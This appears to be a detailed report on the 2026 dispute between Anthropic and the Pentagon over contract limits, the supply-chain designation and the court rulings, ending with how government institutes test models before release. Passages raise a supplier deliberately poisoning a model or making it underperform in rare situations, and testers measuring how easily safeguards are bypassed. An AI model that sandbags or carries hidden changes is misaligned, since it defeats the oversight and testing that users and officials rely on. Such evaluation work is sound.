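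The Pentagon does use contracts to impose its own conditions on how models behave. On October 20 its contracting office issued templates for clauses on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which carry out a 2025 order by President Trump. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that contracting staff must get enough information from a supplier to judge whether a language model complies. They may adapt the wording of the clauses to the risk of each purchase, whereas Hegseth's order on lawful use allows no such flexibility.

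### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 2025 to early March 2026. The two restrictions would have applied even to uses that the government considered lawful, so a change in the law or in the Pentagon's interpretation of it would not have weakened them. But Anthropic could not observe the Pentagon's work, so it was relying on the Pentagon's promise to comply.

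The two sides disagreed most sharply over exceptions. Michael said that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to use Claude for an excluded purpose. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond its usage policy.

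Both accounts may be partly right. Even if the company meant its offer as a concession, an exception that requires the supplier's consent gives the supplier a decision to make during an operation, which a flat ban does not. Michael had good reason to reject settling an urgent military question by phone. The parties could have avoided the need for a call by agreeing in advance on exceptions, such as defense against incoming missiles.

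At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and the government began imposing the penalties that led to the lawsuit.

### OpenAI's agreement

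Hours later OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks. It set three red lines of its own, against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. It also accepted the standard Anthropic had rejected. Under the terms published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

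Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". This restricts less than it may seem to, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. The promise on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence that requires testing before deployment, but the sentence on human control mentions law and policy without a date. Washington Technology's article concludes that only the unpublished terms could settle whether the contract locks in today's standards.

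The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. This wording did little to restrict the purchase of personal data from brokers, which defense intelligence officials consider lawful. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some ChatGPT users organized a boycott. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal was "rushed". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon then agreed on new language but had not formally signed it by March 3.

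Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans at home. This prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The wording on purchased data is a real gain, because the law may well permit that kind of surveillance. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That assurance appears in OpenAI's description of the amendment, not in the contract language it quoted.

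Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the new wording. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which may leave the Pentagon to decide what the prohibition means. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could also exempt information about Americans that turns up during another task. For example, if analysts searched a purchased file of phone locations for foreign agents and the model identified a thousand Americans in the process, the Pentagon could say that it never set out to track any of them.

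OpenAI puts more weight on its technical safeguards than on these clauses. It runs the model in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over the filters and other safeguards, and has employees with security clearances working on the deployment. It says it can update the filters and check for itself that no one crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI can see and stop uses that Anthropic could not on Claude Gov. OpenAI also compared itself with other laboratories, which it said had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies.

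OpenAI also argues that running its models in the cloud keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon. The argument is good when applied to a drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link, but weaker for a network in which a model in a data center picks targets and sends them to weapons elsewhere.

The safeguards and the lawful-use clause may also conflict. If a filter blocks a lawful request, the lawful-use clause supports the Pentagon and the safeguard provisions support OpenAI, and the published terms do not settle which prevails. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that view, keeping the filters depends on the quality of OpenAI's models. Altman expected at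 least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

Documents released to Biddle add to the doubt. The passage that sought models with "minimal refusal rates" came from an update to OpenAI's earlier prototype contract. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon has since said that the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. The classified agreement of February 27 has a section with the same heading as that passage, on testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out the section's text. OpenAI denies supplying models with their "guardrails off".

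If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI says it could end the contract. Tillipman doubts this would help much. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. Other transaction agreements lack even that procedure unless the parties add one, and OpenAI has not said which kind of contract it signed. OpenAI could also end the contract only after the use it objected to had occurred. The Washington Post reported that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

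### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives "lawful operational use" as the common standard at Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Breaking Defense, some of the companies already had contracts at the time of the announcement, and others were still working out the details.

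The companies may have accepted different terms. OpenAI told the Associated Press that its deal was the one it had announced earlier in the year. The Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* also cites a person familiar with one of the agreements, possibly OpenAI's, who said it calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously and requires uses to be consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties.

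More is known about Google's contract, through reporting by The Information. The military may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a clause under which the military "should not" use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

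Google's duty to adjust the filters resolves, in the Pentagon's favor, the question that OpenAI's published terms leave open. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording of a duty in a contract, but the clause may still give an officer or a government lawyer a reason to object to a use.

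| Term | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exclusions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance without appropriate oversight |
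| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight |
| Filters | Claude Gov could not block uses | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Supplier's view of military use | None directly | OpenAI says it can verify its red lines | Not public |

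The Pentagon also wanted several suppliers so that none could restrict it. Michael said that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible". Officials wanted to avoid depending on a single company "or set of limitations", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* (2026). Nvidia and Reflection can also serve this aim because both make open models, which a military can run on its own computers without the supplier's filters.

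Claude remained hard to replace even with the new suppliers. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute. They cited reports that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

Congress knows little more than the public about these contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had told lawmakers almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow lawful operational use. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and why the Pentagon chose Reflection, which had yet to release a model to the public. She also asked whether any company had received narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. The answer would help show whether the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits or mainly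 to the company itself.

### The case for leaving limits to the government

The Pentagon's first argument is that decisions about force should rest with officials who answer to the public, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company over its terms of service. Anthropic accepts this principle. Amodei wrote on February 26 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Some critics of the military accept it too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that it was worrying for private companies to make decisions in warfare that belong to states.

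The claim that a supplier's exclusion takes such a decision away from the government is less convincing. Anthropic's terms would have stopped the military from using Claude for two purposes, but the military could have pursued both by other means. Hegseth himself said that it had many other suppliers. The same point appears in a Lawfare essay as a reason for Congress to act, since the government will get unrestricted AI from someone else if Anthropic keeps its restrictions.

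An exclusion comes closer to a veto when the supplier is hard to replace. If Claude is much better than the alternatives, or if the military has built its targeting system around it, switching models in the middle of a war would be difficult. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during an operation. The court record contradicts this for models already deployed, because the company had no access to them. If OpenAI's description of its filters is accurate, its design gives it more power to interrupt a use than Anthropic had. But Anthropic could still have withheld its next model, and an officer who honored the contract would have had to obey its exclusions during a battle.

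The Pentagon concludes from these premises that it should buy only from companies that accept any lawful use of their models. That is a reasonable purchasing policy for a military that expects to fight on short notice, as long as those companies' models are good enough. No one in the lawsuit disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. But the argument does not justify punishing a company that declines the terms, and it depends on lawmakers to set the limits that suppliers are not allowed to set.

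### The case for letting suppliers decline

Anthropic's argument relies on its knowledge as a developer. A developer has trained the model and studied its failures, so it may see dangers that a customer would discover only in use. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of how "these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the military's expertise. But Anthropic could not see how Claude performed in military operations, while the Pentagon could and also ran its own tests. Each side therefore lacks some of the evidence needed to decide whether a use is safe.

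Amodei added that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". This is a strong reason for caution about autonomous weapons, where a mistake can kill people before anyone corrects it, but better models would weaken it. If later tests showed that a model could distinguish soldiers from civilians more reliably than people do, a company that had relied on this argument alone would have to reconsider its exclusion of autonomous weapons.

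Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly because AI makes it possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate, a problem that a more reliable model would make worse. The company also warned of a kind of failure, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was a judgment about civil liberties, on which it has no more expertise than Congress or the courts. It may still refuse to take part, as a citizen might, but it cannot base that refusal on technical knowledge.

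The last premise is that a seller may refuse to supply a product for a purpose it rejects. American companies generally can, though some laws let the government compel supply in an emergency. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms. That offer addresses much of the complaint about a veto, but only if the military can switch quickly enough to keep working.

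### How ordinary defense contracts treat supplier limits

Defense suppliers commonly set limits on how their products are used. The maker of a military aircraft states how fast the aircraft can safely fly, how much it can carry and when its parts need replacing. Sellers of commercial software restrict what customers may do with it, and Tillipman notes that contractors limit the government's use of their products "all the time". This ordinary practice contradicts the idea that any supplier restriction interferes with military command.

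But an aircraft maker's limits mostly concern what the machine can do and leave the choice of mission to the military. In an emergency, a commander may also exceed a limit and accept the risk. Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons was likewise based on what the technology could do, but the customer could not override it without breaking the contract. Its exclusion of mass surveillance restricted the purposes the technology could be used for from the start.

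For weapons, the closest match to ordinary practice would be a clause requiring the supplier to state that it has not shown the model to be safe for a given use, and to attach the evidence. The military would have to do its own testing before going further, and a named official would have to accept the risk. The military would benefit from the supplier's knowledge without needing the supplier to approve operations. The clause would give little protection if the Pentagon could waive the testing whenever it was short of time.

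The government could also write limits into its own purchase contracts. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that states should turn their legal and policy aims into technical and contractual requirements, which would influence how developers design a system before anyone deploys it. For example, the Pentagon could require targeting software to keep a record of why it proposed each target. Such a rule would apply to all suppliers and leave elected officials in charge, but it would last only as long as those officials wanted it to, unless Congress put it into law.

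## The Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic and the court rulings

When Anthropic kept its two exclusions, the Pentagon went much further than ending the company's contract and buying from someone else. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Secretary Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. A judge in San Francisco struck down one in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

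### From private talks to a public ultimatum

Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated from December 2025, mostly by email, and their messages stayed respectful. Meanwhile, both sides argued in public. In January, Hegseth issued his order on lawful use, and Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei discussed the same subject in a New York Times interview on February 12. News reports citing unnamed people described the disagreement, and Amodei complained to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, about senior officials' public remarks.

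At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as a danger or as essential. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. The government did not dispute her account.

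Amodei replied publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted and that the company had never objected to particular military operations. The president posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before Hegseth's deadline.

### What the government barred, and for whom

Trump's post ordered "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company that does business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military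 suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

The formal determinations, dated March 3, were much narrower. One excluded Anthropic from national security systems, as either a contractor or a subcontractor. The other covered the Pentagon's purchases more widely. The D.C. Circuit noted in an April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had not stopped its contractors from using Claude for other clients. Anthropic received notice of both determinations on March 4. The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

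| Measure | Whom it bound | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | All federal agencies | Any use of Anthropic's technology, after a transition for existing users | Judge Lin found it retaliatory and ordered agencies not to carry it out |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Every company that does business with the military | Any commercial dealings with Anthropic | Judge Lin held it unlawful; the government concedes that no statute allowed it |
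| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, March 3 | The Pentagon and contractors working on national security systems | Anthropic's products in those systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Determination under 41 U.S.C. 4713, March 3 | The Pentagon and its contractors, on Pentagon work | Anthropic's products and services in that work | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In September, a week after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, Michael posted that the company was still designated. He was right, because her ruling did not cover the second determination.

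Many agencies acted before any paperwork existed. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the government's shared AI platform on February 27, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the following days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others cut off access, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

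The posts also worried companies outside government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its Pentagon-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. Yet on March 5 Amodei said publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. Both statements can be true if the estimate covers the posts and Amodei was describing only the formal designation. In April the D.C. Circuit cited his remark when it wrote that the amount of the company's financial harm was not fully clear.

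### The two statutes

Congress passed the first statute in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant faults in military computer systems. It passed the second in 2018 to give similar powers to the rest of the government.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The secretary of defense | The head of any executive agency |
| Risk it addresses | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
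| What it protects | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons | Information and communications technology more broadly |
| Findings the official must make | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Supplier's chance to respond | The statute does not require one in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies acting first |
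| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, under general administrative law | The D.C. Circuit |

The older statute requires checks inside the government instead of a hearing. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. If the government limits disclosure of its decision, the statute bars court review of actions taken "under such authority". Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around that bar, including that the bar may apply only to the decision to keep information secret. In the end, the government filed its entire record publicly.

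The newer statute gives a supplier 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to Lawfare. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on March 9.

The most important difference between the two laws may be that the older one refers to an "adversary" and the newer one to "any person". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger under the older law as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company in a dispute with its customer does not easily fit that description. Under the newer law the government does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary, but it still has to show a risk of sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or manipulation. Much depends on how broadly "manipulate" is read. A supplier might, for example, openly train its next model to refuse more requests. The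 law could cover that model if manipulation means any deliberate change to how a product works. If the word takes its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously" beside it, the law requires something hostile or concealed.

### The four-page memorandum

The Pentagon's justification for the older designation was essentially a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2, the first working day after Hegseth's post. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that the model might degrade as the company added new data, and that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

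He then explained why a business disagreement had become a security threat. Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law. He said it had also sought a role in approving operations and had grown "increasingly hostile" in the press while talks continued. Finally, he said the company's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

The evidence submitted to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted the memorandum's main technical claims, because Anthropic has no access to an installed model and the model does not change by itself. The government produced nothing to rebut this. On March 17 Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only updates. By summer the government's lawyers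 wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would "poison" a future model before delivering it.

The memorandum's complaint about an active operation turned out to be based on a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software company. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

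### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Lin paused the older designation and the two posts on March 26 and ruled on the merits on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing, misapplied the statute and given reasons that did not match its conduct.

The government argued that the case was about contract terms and involved no protected speech. Lin replied that the limits of military AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a negotiation. She drew her evidence of motive largely from officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "arrogance", and Michael had cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason the risk had grown. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not shown this,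 since Anthropic's exclusions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and granted the company a Top Secret clearance.

Lin also relied on the timing, which is weaker evidence than the officials' language. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had set that date three days earlier, and Anthropic had by then refused his terms. At the July hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

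Due process normally requires the government to warn a company and hear its side before attaching an official stigma that takes away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis of the designation only after it sued. The government could have skipped the warning in an emergency, but it showed no urgency. A hearing would probably have helped, because Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models. Lin drew on a case from nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company" without proper notice.

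Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, so an open refusal to accept contract terms did not qualify. The Pentagon also skipped several required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress contained any discussion of such measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although the regulations required it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that a reorganization had given his office this work, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

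Lin called the designation arbitrary because officials' behavior did not match their stated fear. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". From April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos. Officials who expected a supplier to sabotage their weapons would be unlikely to negotiate a new contract with it. The government's filings maintained that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which weakens the other possible reading of the email, that Michael thought acceptable terms would restore his trust.

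Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she found that five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had made no final decision. She also left the Pentagon free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

In the Washington case, a panel of three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the newer determination while they considered it. They wrote that Anthropic had raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they had found no precedent that helped much. But they thought a court's interference in military supply during a war was more serious than "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms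 use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The judges asked the parties to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the May 19 hearing, two of them seemed to think Anthropic might lose even if the answer favored it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable". Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Both suggested that this unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough for the Pentagon to see a possible risk. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reports that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

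The panel split the same way on September 25, when Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and Rao joined it. Katsas attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal "to relax contractual prohibitions" on the use of Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had enough reason to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems created a security risk covered by the 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's phrase "ample support".

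Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology is part of the secretary's job. He held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The constitutional holding goes further than the government needed on the statute, because it also rejects the claims that this determination was retaliatory and procedurally unfair.

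Henderson's dissent concerned the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Her objection is central to the case because if Anthropic's conduct fell outside that definition, Hegseth could not use the law, however much deference he deserved.

### Where the courts differ

The rulings conflict partly because the two courts faced different questions. Lin reviewed measures including the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own work, which could be lawful even if the broader bans were not. The statutes also differ, and one that covers "any person" is easier for the Pentagon to satisfy than one that covers an "adversary".

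The courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that anger at Anthropic's public statements drove the March 3 designation. The D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in a determination the same secretary made that day after the same negotiations. They also differ on how far judges should defer to the military. Lin did not accept deference as a substitute for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage a model, while Katsas left the judgment about a new and unpredictable technology largely to the secretary.

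In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Courts often use dictionaries for words that a statute leaves undefined, but the criticism is stronger here because nearly all the words around the disputed ones describe hostile conduct.

The courts also interpreted some of the facts differently, most clearly in the D.C. Circuit's preliminary April order, which did not decide the merits.

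| Question | D.C. Circuit, April 8 | Judge Lin, August 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's control of Claude | The Pentagon relies on the company for regular updates with built-in safeguards | The company cannot reach an installed model, and the Pentagon tests and approves each new one |
| Use of Claude in a military operation | The two sides recently disagreed about uses that the Pentagon considered permitted | An executive asked a question, and Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object |
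| Amodei's leaked memo accusing the Pentagon of "straight up lies" | A sign that the relationship had broken down | No evidence that officials knew of it when they made the designation |
| Effect on speech | Anthropic had not shown that the dispute silenced it | The measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, which the government did not contest |
| Harm | "Relatively contained" and mainly financial | The measures threatened to cripple the company |

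Both descriptions of control over the model are accurate, but one concerns future versions of Claude and the other mostly concerns versions already installed. Lin's argument about the leaked memo is stronger on the question of why Hegseth acted, since the press published the memo a day after he signed. The memo was more relevant to the D.C. Circuit's question in April of whether a court should make the two sides keep working together.

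### Whether the Pentagon needed a designation

The government's best argument is that the military depends on future models, and outsiders cannot fully inspect how each new version of Claude is trained. Tests sample a model's behavior and could miss a tendency to refuse or perform badly in rare situations. Any supplier could deliver such a model, deliberately or by accident, but Anthropic had told the Pentagon that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A cautious officer could see this as a motive to do so deliberately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, wrote that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its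 business.

The strongest counterargument is that the Pentagon could have bought from another company. It decides when to install a new model, so if it distrusted the next version of Claude, it could have kept the old one or chosen a competitor's. OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks on the evening of Hegseth's post, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. In court in San Francisco, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left distrust of the company as the only reason to single it out.

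But ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products, and much of the military's use ran through companies such as Palantir. This is a real gap in the reply. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never mentioned the problem and that ordinary rules already deal with it. After a proper process, the government can suspend or debar a supplier, and contractors then generally may not give it subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude. The Pentagon could have closed the gap by writing a ban on Claude into its contracts, as its chief information officer told staff to do on March 5.

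The Pentagon therefore has a reasonable case for removing Claude from military systems, even if Anthropic never intended any harm, but a much weaker one for calling the company a supply-chain risk. It could have achieved the same result through purchasing decisions, without a public accusation or a statutory shortcut. No court has upheld the broadest measures. The government stopped defending the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, but it never withdrew the ban and refused to agree to a court order against it.

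### The friend-of-the-court briefs

An unusual range of outside groups filed briefs to advise the courts. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one, by Thayer, for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former defense secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, supported it in a personal capacity. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which favors free markets and limited government, called the Pentagon's action overreach. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) also filed in San Francisco, with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute.

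The number of briefs is weak evidence about the law, and fifteen of them did not persuade the majority. The trade associations' accounts are more useful because their members sell to the government. In San Francisco they described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and confusion over products that already contained work done with Claude, and said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. ACT | The App Association (2026) warned that such actions could deter small software firms from federal work. These groups have an interest in limiting penalties against suppliers, but their reports of canceled work match what Anthropic's own customers did in March.

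Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies told Judge Lin that the measures would "chill" debate among the people who best understand the technology's dangers. If they are right, the government would lose warnings it has few other ways to get.

### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that letting the September ruling stand would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A majority of the active judges would have to agree to a rehearing, and they rarely do.

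Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that a rehearing was likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to intervene, but not how often it declined to. The Hesai ruling may give the judges another reason to rehear the case. The court held in August that the Pentagon should have heard Hesai, a Chinese company, before labeling it, yet in September the panel upheld a determination against Anthropic, an American company that had received no hearing in advance. The 2018 law's exception for urgent cases could explain the difference, if the Pentagon's need was urgent.

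In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again. The Ninth Circuit could agree with the D.C. Circuit about deference and still uphold Lin's decision under the older statute. Whatever it decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law unless the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court sets the September ruling aside.

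## How government institutes test models before release

The judges who upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic worried that outsiders could not predict how its models would behave. One way to reduce that uncertainty is for a government body to test a model before the public can use it. The best-known testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither can demand access to an unreleased model, so both rely on developers agreeing to provide it.

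### What a company hands over

Testers first get access to an early version of the model, which normally stays on the company's servers while they send it prompts. Developers also frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

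Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure the most it could help a criminal who bypassed them or stole its weights, and a version with safeguards to measure how hard they are to bypass. A model that could guide an amateur through part of the work of making a pathogen is much less worrying if bypassing its safeguards takes weeks rather than ten minutes.

Some companies also give testers access that customers don't have. For tests in 2025, Anthropic gave the two institutes prototypes of its safeguards, documents on how they worked, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. OpenAI let UK AISI switch off individual protections and read the reasoning produced by its software for detecting dangerous biology questions. With this access, testers can see which layer of protection stopped an attack and how close the attack came to succeeding.

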